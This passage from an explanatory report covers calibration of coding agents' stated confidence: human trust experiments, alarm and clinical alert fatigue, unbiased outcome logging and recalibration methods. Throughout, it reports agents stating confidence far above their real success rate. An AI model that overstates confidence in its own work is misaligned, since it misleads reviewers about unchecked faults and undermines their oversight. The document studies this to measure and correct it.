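A correct answer can reverse most of the drop in perceived accuracy. If the AI is right the next time it states 90%, this group's learning rates after a correct answer (0.29 for b and 0.55 for w) bring perceived accuracy back up to 88%. But baseline trust is still lower than at the start and sensitivity is higher, so the person now gives an answer marked 60% a 64% chance of being right, down from 71%. In the experiment, average baseline trust in the overconfident AI fell from 0.62 to −1.9. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in all three groups whose figures were in the right order, so these people ended up relying more on differences between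 the figures than they had at the start.

When the figure was inverted, so that high confidence meant a wrong answer, people came closer to ignoring it. In that group, 44% of people correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Their sensitivity ended at 0.01 on average, so they had stopped believing that high confidence meant a right answer but had not learned that it meant a wrong one. Those who did learn ended at −2.15. The main difference was in how they reacted to wrong answers, after which the learners updated w at a rate of 0.50 and the others at 0.015.

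The people who didn't learn judged answers less accurately because they ignored the figure. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly from the figure alone, because the figures for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply an AUROC above 0.99 for the three ordered versions. But for the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, the confidence reported after the work had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58.

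That difference limits what we can learn about code review from the experiment. For the example agent, b should be about −0.3 and w about 0.4, which turns its three figures into 71%, 56% and 47%. A reviewer who began with the average participant's beliefs would have to learn to give the figure less weight, lowering w from 0.69 to 0.4. Participants who saw the ordered figures learned to give them more weight. Li and Steyvers didn't test a flat or nearly flat figure, so we don't know how soon people would notice that such a figure carries little information.

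Real feedback is also slower. Li and Steyvers's participants saw 50 outcomes in about nine minutes, while a reviewer who learns of five outcomes a week would need ten weeks to see as many. By then, the reviewer may have forgotten the confidence figures given for the early changes.

### A run of confident errors

A few glaring mistakes can lower trust for a long time, even if the figure is reliable afterwards. In an experiment reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether an AI had answered a question correctly and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants learned the outcome after every bet.

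A control group saw 60 answers with helpful confidence figures. A second group saw ten such answers, then five wrong ones marked with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more with helpful figures. The second group bet 5 cents on average and made correct judgments 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. They estimated the drop in each person's bets from before the errors to after them, and also compared the groups' average bets:

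| Confident errors | Estimated drop in bet | Average bet up to answer 40 | Average bet after answer 40 | Correct judgments after answer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 0.5 cents | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 0.8 cents | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 1.4 cents | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 1.2 cents | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 0.9 cents | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

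The drop after a single error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). After three or more errors, the drops were statistically significant, and average bets had hardly recovered by the end of the session.

Yet these people still used the figure, though they had become less willing to stake money on what they concluded from it. About 70% of the later answers were right, so someone who ignored the figure and always said "right" would have been correct about 70% of the time. After answer 40, the people who had seen five confident errors were correct 90% of the time. Because the questions were fictional, they could hardly have managed that without using the figure.

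Their caution hurt their results because the figure had become reliable again. In the helpful stretches, every answer marked above 55% was right. If an agent remains overconfident, caution is justified. The slow recovery matters more to a company that corrects its agent's figures after months of bad ones, because reviewers may keep discounting the figures even once they are accurate.

Correct answers with low confidence did less damage than confident errors. Five of them reduced later winnings from 5.2 to 4.2 cents per answer, while five confident errors reduced them to 4.0. Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the AI made confident errors only in trivia or only in mathematics, bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. Confidently wrong database changes could similarly make a reviewer doubt the same agent's documentation edits, even if 90% of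 those are right.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people watch an AI classify 14 images with at most one mistake. Trust depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was. The AI gave no confidence figures, but the result suggests that two reviewers who see an agent make the same number of errors could trust it differently.

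### False alarms and false all-clears

Research on alarms is older and deals more directly with ignoring. People respond less after many false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or almost none.

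Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 25% of them, they are right 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. A code reviewer who behaved this way would read 30 of the 100 changes marked 95%, because 30% of them are faulty. Chosen at random, those 30 changes would contain about nine of the 30 faults, so the reviewer would miss 21. Counting 1 for each change read and 10 for each missed fault, the total would be 240, compared with 100 for reading them all.

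Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found more people who ignored alarms altogether. Their 56 students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90% across students. The students learned their share in 100 practice trials, and the researchers then told them the exact numbers. The students could not check whether an alarm was true. Among the 35 students for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

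Manzey and colleagues consider ignoring alarms a rational choice in the experiment, because both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty and ignoring alarms left more time for another paid task. The participants were in a similar position to the reviewer whose decision is the same at every confidence level.

But in a second experiment, 80 other students could check an alarm in about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect nearly vanished. Even when only one alarm in ten was true, nobody ignored 90% or more of them, and most people checked almost every time. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference. The effect partly returned when the researchers gave people a third task to do at the same time. The 12 people who had this extra task and one true alarm in ten ignored most alarms, and three of them ignored more than 90%.

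Reviewers can also check a change by reading it, so the experiments that allowed checks resemble code review more closely. These experiments suggest that people who distrust a signal will check for themselves if they have time. But a half-hour reading is much more work than an eight-second check, and it can still miss a fault.

The comparison with the cry-wolf effect has another limit. That effect leads people to disbelieve alarms, but an overconfident agent mostly errs by giving false all-clears, and the main danger with this agent is that reviewers believe them. If a reviewer skips changes marked above 90%, then "95%" works as an all-clear, and it is wrong 30% of the time. The lower figures work as alarms, and 46% of them are true.

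Manzey and colleagues also measured how often people checked all-clears, shown as green lights, when they knew the error rates. When people had one other task, they checked almost none of the green lights that were right 98% of the time, but about 40% of those that were right 93% of the time. With two other tasks, they checked only about 9% of the green lights that were right 93% of the time. Even when 28% of the green lights were wrong, they checked only about 30% of them.

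Busy reviewers who know that changes marked "95%" are right only 70% of the time might do the same and accept most of those changes unread. They would have more reason to check than the students did, since missing a fault in the example is ten times as bad as having to read a change. In the experiment, students lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a false alarm.

Some people outside the laboratory aren't put off by false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings that aircraft might come too close to each other, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the warning, which suggests they were relying on their own view of the traffic. An experienced reviewer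 may likewise form an opinion from the code and pay little attention to the agent's confidence, whether or not it is accurate.

People also ignore signals for reasons other than unreliability. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored warning sounds at both high and low reliability. If some reviewers never used the confidence figure, their indifference isn't evidence of how accurate the figure is.

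Other people keep following a poor aid even after ample opportunity to learn that it is poor. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students to pick out faulty products by the length of bars on a screen. An automated aid recommended passing or removing each product, and it was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the others. Without the aid, the students' performance was equivalent to about 81% correct, so those with the 70% aid should have ignored it.

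Instead they followed the weak aid some of the time, and their performance over 200 decisions fell to the equivalent of about 79%. Telling them after every decision whether they had been right made no difference. Their trust in the aid was low, at just over 2 on a five-point scale, but they kept using it. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people may feel they ought to use something introduced as help. The aid gave a recommendation with no confidence figure, and a recommendation may be harder to disregard than a percentage beside a finished change.

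### Computer alerts that doctors override

Studies of clinicians provide evidence from real work over longer periods. Hospital software warns clinicians about risks such as allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and they can override the warnings. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, depending on the study.

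Doctors can override a warning without ignoring it. For example, a doctor may override an allergy warning because the patient has taken the drug safely before. Expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, where doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. The difference is modest, but it suggests that many of the overrides involved some thought.

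Repetition seems to reduce attention. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 330,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

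Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no pattern of acceptance declining with time alone. They cite an earlier study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell slowly, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. These are observational data, so busy clinicians with complicated patients may differ from others in ways the analysis missed. Still, neither result looks like people abandoning a signal after a few bad experiences.

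A confidence figure that accompanies every change is at least as repetitive as these reminders. If half of an agent's changes are marked "95%", reviewers may stop noticing the number because it seldom varies, however well calibrated it is. An alert interrupts a doctor and usually requires a click, but a reviewer can skip a percentage without doing anything, so the figure is easier to ignore and less annoying to keep. One hospital doctor in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described no fatigue from ineffective alerts, because the staff didn't rely on them. Reviewers who have given up on a confidence figure may be just as untroubled and never complain about it. Hospitals can at least see from override records when clinicians reject alerts, but a company usually has no record of whether anyone looked at the percentage.

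### Whether reviewers stop reading quickly

In tianpan.co's story, users give up after three confident errors. A rough calculation shows when that many errors justify distrust. Suppose a reviewer wonders whether changes marked 95% are right 95% of the time or only 70%. An error is six times as likely if the true rate is 70% (0.30 / 0.05), and a correct change is about 1.36 times as likely if it is 95% (0.95 / 0.70).

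If three of the first ten changes marked 95% are wrong, that result is about 25 times more likely if the true success rate is 70% than if it is 95%. If three of the first 40 are wrong, the result is about 370 times more likely at 95% than at 70%. Ten outcomes can therefore be enough to justify distrust, but a reviewer who remembers the three failures and forgets the 37 successes will distrust a figure they should believe.

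There is reasonably good evidence that people quickly discount a figure, but much weaker evidence that they quickly ignore it. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, three confident errors lowered people's bets for the rest of the session, but people kept using the figure. Wiczorek and Meyer's students also kept using an aid that made their performance worse. People showed signs of ignoring an aid outright mainly when its figure was inverted, when they couldn't check alarms that were often false, or when they had too much else to do.

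None of these experiments followed professional reviewers who saw an AI system's stated confidence every day and learned the outcomes weeks later. A nearly flat figure would plausibly be "quickly disregarded", but this still needs testing. A company could test it on its own staff by showing the figure on a random half of changes and hiding it on the rest. If reviewers spend as much time on changes marked 95% whether or not they can see the number, the figure probably isn't affecting what they read.

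## What counts as an outcome, and how to record it without bias

That experiment would show whether a company's reviewers use the figure. To find out whether they should use it, the company needs to know which changes were right. The 200 changes in the running example came with that information, but real changes don't. Someone has to define "right", wait for the evidence and check changes that nobody has complained about. An error at any of these stages can make an overconfident agent look well calibrated.

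### Rain forecasts and code changes

Weather forecasters have an unusually easy outcome to record. The US National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability* defines a 40% chance of rain as a 40% chance that at least 0.01 inch will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period, such as noon to 6 p.m. Within hours, a rain gauge shows whether that much fell. The gauge collects rain whatever the forecast was, so forecasters learn what happened on their 10% days as well as their 90% days. They also get new outcomes every day, and their forecasts don't affect whether it rains.

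People can become well calibrated under these conditions. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that US forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures.

A forecaster can be calibrated for one event and not for a similar one. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at a typical point in the metropolitan area and the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges spread across it. Over the winter of 1972–73, rain fell at a typical gauge in 22.7% of the forecast periods, and the average forecast for it was within 0.2 percentage points of that. Rain fell somewhere in the area in 33.2% of periods, but the average forecast for that was only 24.0%. The forecasters had written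 definitions of both events but still usually gave the same number for each. In 59 of the 771 sets of forecasts, they rated rain somewhere in the area as less likely than rain at one particular gauge, although rain at any gauge counts as rain in the area.

The OpenAI code-review prompt from the first section defines the event far less carefully than those instructions did. AI-written code also differs from rain in other ways:

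| | Rain forecast | AI-written code change |
|---|---|---|
| When the outcome arrives | Within hours | Minutes for tests, hours or days for a merge, months for a hidden fault |
| How clear it is | The gauge holds 0.01 inch or it doesn't | Tests, experts and users can disagree |
| How many outcomes there are | One for every forecast | One for every change that someone checks |
| Whether the figure affects it | No | Often, because people treat high- and low-confidence changes differently |

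People check only some of the changes that agents produce. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' proposed changes to open-source projects had no recorded human review.

### What "90% confident" could refer to

A 90% confidence score on a change could mean a 90% chance that the change passes its tests, gets merged, lasts 90 days without a revert, or satisfies an expert. An agent can be calibrated for one of these outcomes and badly overconfident for another.

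Passing tests is the quickest outcome to record, and a company can record it for every change. But tests miss a lot, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 changes to three open-source projects, written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence in every change and 80% of them pass, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated to the tests. If maintainers would accept only half of the changes that pass and none that fail, that confidence is 40 percentage points too high as a prediction of whether they would accept a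 change.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem. Some tests give different results on different runs.

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) compared two definitions of correctness on single lines that GPT-3.5, now an old model, filled in for real Python projects. About 33% of the lines passed all the tests, while 24% exactly matched the original programmer's line. Without correction, the several kinds of confidence figure studied, including token probabilities and stated confidence, were well calibrated only for exact matches in this line-completion task, and poorly calibrated for passing tests.

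Merging depends on more than correctness. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 changes by five coding agents. Projects had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The success rate is 71.5% if open changes count as failures and 76.8% if they are excluded. A rejection may also have nothing to do with the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite one study in which only 35.7% of rejected changes reflected a clear failure by the agent, and another in which a common reason for rejection was that a different change had already solved the problem.

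A merge can also give the agent too much credit. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 325 merged changes that a public dataset attributed to agents. In 28% of them, people had written some or all of the substantive code.

A revert, which undoes a change, is stronger evidence of a fault. But people can also repair faulty code and keep it, and a record of reverts leaves those faults out. Counting every later edit as a failure would overstate the number of faults. Rahman and colleagues followed code from 2,794 merged changes until the end of 2025 and found that only 36% of the later commits that modified agents' code were bug fixes, while 38% were improvements or new features. The failure rate would also depend on whether lines or files were counted. For four coding assistants, mainly GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, later work had modified 24% of the lines they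 added but 81% of the files they touched.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked specifically for repairs by following 4,505 merged agent changes for 30 days. They found that 22.9% were followed by a bug fix that touched at least one of the same files. Human annotators and an AI judge then decided whether each fix repaired the earlier change, and they found such a repair for only 4.5% of all the changes. An agent that gave every change 95% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated if success meant no confirmed repair within 30 days, but 18 points overconfident if it meant no later bug fix in the same files. Even the confirmed repairs cover only faults that somebody noticed.

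An expert's verdict comes closest to what a reviewer wants to know, but experts are expensive and inconsistent. METR gave maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, without telling them where any change came from. The maintainers accepted only 68%. They also rejected some AI-written changes over style or project standards, so an expert should record separately whether the code works and whether it is good enough to merge.

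To decide whether a change needs reading, a company can sensibly count it as correct if an expert who carefully reads the submitted version finds nothing that must be fixed before merging. Tests, merges and reverts are useful additional evidence, but the company should record each under its own name.

### What Greptile, Atlassian and Cognition measured

Three companies that sell AI coding tools have published results linking a score to an outcome. The companies produced the numbers themselves, and all three outcomes are proxies.

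*How to Make LLMs Shut Up* (Choi, 2024) reports that Greptile's review tool at first left so many comments that developers ignored them all. Greptile classed about 19% of the tool's past comments as good, 2% as wrong and 79% as nits, which were true but unimportant to the developer. It then had a language model rate the severity of each comment from 1 to 10 and dropped those below 7. This failed because the model's judgment of its own output was "nearly random". Severity is different from confidence, but these ratings were also a model's untested opinion of its own work.

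Greptile had more success using developers' past reactions. It converted each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then blocked any new comment that closely resembled at least three comments the same team had voted down, unless it also resembled three the team had liked. Within two weeks, the share of comments that developers addressed before merging rose from 19% to over 55%.

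Developers' reactions show what they care about, which is different from what is true. By Greptile's count, 98% of the original comments were true, so a model that marked every comment 98% confident would have been calibrated to truth, but its confidence would have been 79 points above the share of comments that developers addressed. The filter also stops the company from learning about its mistakes. After a team votes down three warnings of one kind, it sees few others like them, so nobody finds out whether a later one was important. The address rate can rise even if the filter removes good comments, and Choi gives no count of those.

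Atlassian trained a separate predictor to select comments from its own code-review agent. The predictor reads the text of a comment and estimates the chance that it will lead the author to change the code. In the training data, a comment counted as a success if the author later changed the line it was attached to. The first version learned from about 10,000 comments in a limited set of projects, and about 40% of the comments that the tool posted led to a change. The rate fell to about 33% when Atlassian extended the tool to all its projects, then returned to about 40% after the company retrained the predictor on some 53,000 comments from the wider set. The original training comments apparently didn't represent the projects added later, although Atlassian had no comparison group to rule out other causes.

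An author may change a line for reasons unrelated to the comment, or fix the problem somewhere else. Even a wrong comment can count as a success. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Atlassian engineer who called a suggestion good but incorrect, and said it had highlighted something worth explaining in the code. If the engineer added that explanation on the same line, the log would record a success. An ignored comment isn't necessarily wrong, since only 44% of human reviewers' comments led to a change. Atlassian also asked engineers to rate comments with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they rarely did.

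Using a change to the commented line as the outcome favours some kinds of comment over others. Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, analysed 4,000 of the Atlassian agent's comments. Developers changed the exact line after 43.3% of comments about readability and 41.9% of those about bugs, but only 28.6% of those about design, which often call for broader changes. A predictor trained on this outcome could score a suggestion to rename a variable above a sound objection to the design.

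Cognition's claim that green-rated Devin sessions are twice as likely as red ones to end in a merge concerns discrimination, not calibration. The rating can also affect whether a merge happens. When it isn't green, Devin asks clarifying questions, and a developer's answers can raise the rating. Devin rates its confidence at several points in a session, so a task might start red and finish green, and the reported ratio could depend on which rating Cognition used. Customers can also have Devin rate a list of tasks and work only on those with the highest ratings, which leaves the others with no outcome.

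### Changes that nobody checks

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 800 changes, and 200 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 40 of the faulty changes, and the company logs all the others as correct. The log shows 760 correct changes out of 800, or 95%, but the true figure is 600, or 75%. The agent is overconfident by 15 points, but the log makes it look underconfident by 5. If the company used this log to correct the agent's stated confidence, it would raise that figure from 90% to 95%.

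The obvious remedy is to record unread changes as "not checked" and calculate accuracy from the rest. Whether this works depends on how the reviewers found the 40 faulty changes:

| What reviewers did | Accuracy if unread changes count as correct | Accuracy among changes read | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 160 at random and caught every fault in them | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| Read 80 that looked suspicious and caught every fault in them | 95% | 50% | 75% |
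| Read all 800 and caught one fault in five | 95% | 95% | 75% |

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. A company that automatically approves every change marked 90% or more has the same gap in its records.

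Checking different outputs in different ways also distorts the results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, and the researchers judged the other 74 by other evidence. In code review, a company might judge high-confidence changes by automated tests and low-confidence changes by expert reading. Suppose 80% of changes in each group would pass the tests and 40% would satisfy an expert. The log would show 80% accuracy for the high-confidence group and 40% for the low-confidence group, even though the two groups were equally good.

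Statisticians can correct for selective checking if they know how likely each output was to be checked. In the original example, the agent gave 100 changes a confidence of 95%, and 30 of them were faulty. If reviewers read ten of the 100 at random, each stands for ten changes. On average they would find three faults, which scales up to the true total of 30. But a sample of ten could easily contain one fault or five, and the estimate would then be 10 or 50. Such corrections are unreliable when they depend on so few cases.

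The methods in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) also assume that the data are "missing at random". For code review, this means that among changes with the same recorded details, faulty ones are no more likely than others to be checked. Reviewers violate this assumption whenever they pick a change because something in the code looks odd, but the log doesn't record what they noticed.

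### A blind random audit

The company can avoid most of these difficulties by drawing 100 of the 800 changes at random, including some already merged, and having experts read them carefully. They should find about 25 faulty changes, with a margin of error of about 8 points. This would contradict both the log's 95% and the agent's 90%. The chance of drawing ten or fewer faulty changes is below one in a thousand. At half an hour per change, the audit would take 50 hours.

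Auditors miss faults too. If they caught only four in five, they would find about 20 faulty changes and estimate the agent's accuracy at 80%, which is too high but still low enough to expose the problem. The company can estimate how many faults its auditors miss by mixing in changes with known faults. It can also include changes it knows are sound, much as METR included human-written changes that projects had already merged.

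Auditors should not see the confidence figure. If a high-confidence label sways them as it did the people in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, they will pass more of the changes marked 90% because of the mark, and the audit results will seem to confirm the figure. For the same reason, the company should also hide the first reviewer's decision and any assurances from the agent, such as a note that the change "definitely" fixes a crash.

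Using another AI model to judge outcomes could make a larger audit practical, but people would have to check its verdicts. A human annotator agreed with Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' AI judge in 54 of the 60 cases where it classed a later change as a repair. Goldman and colleagues used an AI judge to sort comments by type, and its labels agreed only moderately with people's. A company should also avoid using the agent's own model as the judge, because the recorded outcome would then be the system's assessment of its own work.

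If the company can't check a large enough sample at every confidence level, it should concentrate on the changes reviewers are most likely to skip.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Merge decisions can take anywhere from minutes to weeks. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, the median decision took less than an hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. The averages were about 19 hours for Codex and more than 80 for the other two. A log that covers only the quickest decisions could therefore misrepresent an agent's work.

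Failures can also be known sooner than successes. If the event is "no revert within 90 days", a failure is known on the day of the revert, but a success is known only after the full 90 days. Thirty days after a company merges 100 changes, its log might contain five failures and no successes. Counting only the known outcomes gives an accuracy of zero, while counting the pending changes as successes gives 95%. Neither is a sound estimate of the accuracy after 90 days.

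The simplest solution is to include only changes that are at least 90 days old, whether or not someone has reverted them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did the same with a 30-day window, and had to drop 67 of the 130 merged changes by Anthropic's Claude Code. Rahman and colleagues used survival analysis, which can also use the incomplete histories of newer code.

A shorter window gives an earlier warning. Half of the repairs that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week. But some problems take much longer to appear, so a first week without repairs doesn't prove that a change is sound. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the median time to modification was about 40 days among lines that someone eventually modified. With a long window, though, the company may have replaced the model by the time the results are complete.

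### Figures that change the outcome

A confidence figure can help cause or prevent the event it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), such a prediction can become a self-fulfilling prophecy or make itself inaccurate.

Greptile's current scores could be self-fulfilling. Greptile's *AI Code Reviews* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, changes with a score of 4 or 5 took a median of 1.3 hours to merge, compared with 3.0 hours for those with lower scores. The company presents this as evidence that the scores are useful, but it also advises developers to merge high-scoring changes immediately or after minor fixes and to rework or rethink the others, while warning that a high score "doesn't mean nothing is wrong". If developers followed that advice, high-scoring changes would merge faster even if the scores were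 random. Devin's ratings could have the opposite effect, since a red rating leads to questions whose answers may prevent the predicted failure.

Good calibration can't rule out this kind of influence. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that predictions can be perfectly calibrated, even within subgroups, and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose reviewers ignore the code and merge each change with a probability equal to the stated confidence. If an agent marks everything 50%, they will merge about half of its changes at random. The 50% figure will be perfectly calibrated to merging but contain no information about the code.

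In medicine, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can harm patients and still discriminate well after doctors start using it. This could happen if doctors withheld a treatment from patients predicted to do poorly, who then did poorly without it. The paper also argues that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it can't have changed patients' outcomes.

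Code review can avoid this dilemma if the company records whether each change was correct as submitted, because a reviewer's later repairs don't alter that. In the original example, the agent gave 40 changes a confidence of 60%, and 18 were correct. If reviewers repaired the other 22 before merging, a log of final versions would show 100% accuracy and make the agent look badly underconfident, while a log of submitted versions would still show 45%. Reviewers can therefore use the confidence figure to prevent faults without changing its calibration as measured on submitted versions.

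### What the log should contain

The log needs a row for every output, including those that reviewers rejected, software filtered out or nobody read. Each row should contain the following fields:

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version submitted, with the date | Keeps later human repairs out of the outcome and starts the follow-up period |
| Model version, full prompt, tools and settings | A change in any of these can alter the figure or the quality of the work |
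| Confidence figure as the model stated it, and when | An agent may revise its confidence as it works |
| What the reviewer saw | Shows whether the figure could have influenced the verdict |
| Project, type of task and size of change | Allows separate checks on, for example, database changes |
| Event definition and follow-up period | Keeps test results, merges and expert verdicts apart |
| Outcome: correct, wrong, pending or not checked | Stops silence from counting as success |
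| Date of the outcome, who or what established it, and how | Reveals whether some outputs faced a stricter check than others |
| Reason for the check, and the chance of selection if it was random | Allows a correction for selective checking |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | Separates faults from matters of style or a change of plan |

Past outcomes may not apply after the model version or prompt changes. Atlassian's rate of successful comments stayed steady when it switched its review agent from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5, but its score came from a separate predictor that stayed the same. Stated confidence, by contrast, comes from the model itself, and even rewording the request can change it. A company should therefore analyse outcomes separately for each combination of model and prompt until it has evidence that they are similar enough to combine.

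It should also select changes for the audit automatically when the agent submits them. If managers choose the sample months later, they may favour the changes they remember, which are likely to include the ones that caused trouble.

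## Correcting the figure with recorded outcomes

A company with such a log can use it to correct the agent's figures in three ways. Recalibration leaves the agent unchanged and replaces each stated figure with how often past changes with that figure succeeded. A separate predictor estimates the chance of success from other evidence too, such as the type of task and the test results. A company that controls the model can also train it to state more accurate figures. The cost rises sharply from the first method to the last, but recalibration doesn't help if the agent's figures don't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

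### A lookup table, a curve or a staircase

The simplest recalibration is a lookup table. The company groups past changes by stated confidence, calculates the share that were correct at each level, and from then on shows that share instead of the stated confidence. The corrected figures of 70, 60 and 45% for the agent with 200 changes came from such a table. This method requires no assumption about how confidence relates to accuracy, but each row needs its own outcomes, so the table can't correct a confidence level the agent has never stated before, such as 90%.

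Platt scaling fills such gaps by fitting a smooth curve. If c is the stated figure and r the corrected one, then

log(r / (1 − r)) = a × log(c / (1 − c)) + b

This has the same form as Li and Steyvers's model of how people adjust to an AI's confidence, except that a program chooses a and b to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. With a = 0.4 and b = −0.3, which fit the 200 changes well, the agent's three figures become 71%, 56% and 47%. The method can also correct figures the agent has never used, so 90% would become 64%. But the method assumes that one curve of this shape fits every level of confidence.

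Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It starts from the lookup table and finds any drop in the share correct from one confidence level to the next. Suppose 20 of 40 changes marked 60% are correct, 8 of 20 marked 70% and 56 of 80 marked 90%. The shares are 50%, 40% and 70%, so the first two are in the wrong order. The method merges them and gives both levels their combined share, 28 out of 60, or 47%. It repeats this until no drops remain, and the result is a step function.

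Isotonic regression fits a step function, which can follow bends that Platt scaling's single curve can't. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that isotonic regression often reduced expected calibration error (ECE) the most. But it can also fit noise in a small sample. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) tested both methods on three models of cancer survival, using about 360 cases for fitting. Platt scaling improved the calibration of all three, but after isotonic regression each model failed the calibration check in four of five test groups.

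Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how much data each method needs. They worked with Laya, a model that picks from a list of options, such as categories for a support ticket, and computes a probability for each. Their 1,065 questions were synthetic, with answers from another language model, and fell into four groups by type and number of options. Before any correction, ECE averaged 0.143 across the groups. Afterwards it was:

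| Method | Outcomes needed per group | ECE on the cases used for fitting | ECE on other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 20 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Lookup table | 40 | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 0.000 | 0.074 |

The second column gives the number of outcomes that brought ECE on other cases below 65% of its original value. That is a modest target. Proving that the corrected figure is well calibrated takes far more outcomes, as the clinical studies found.

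Temperature scaling needs the least data because it fits only one number, by which it divides the log-odds. It lacks the b in Platt scaling, and Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that this can make it useless for stated confidence. Log-odds are zero at 50%, so dividing them never moves a figure from one side of 50% to the other. A model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time will stay overconfident whatever number the company picks. Google's Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE only to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested would probably need the b as well, since the agents' changes passed between 22% and 35% of the time.

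### Testing a correction on other cases

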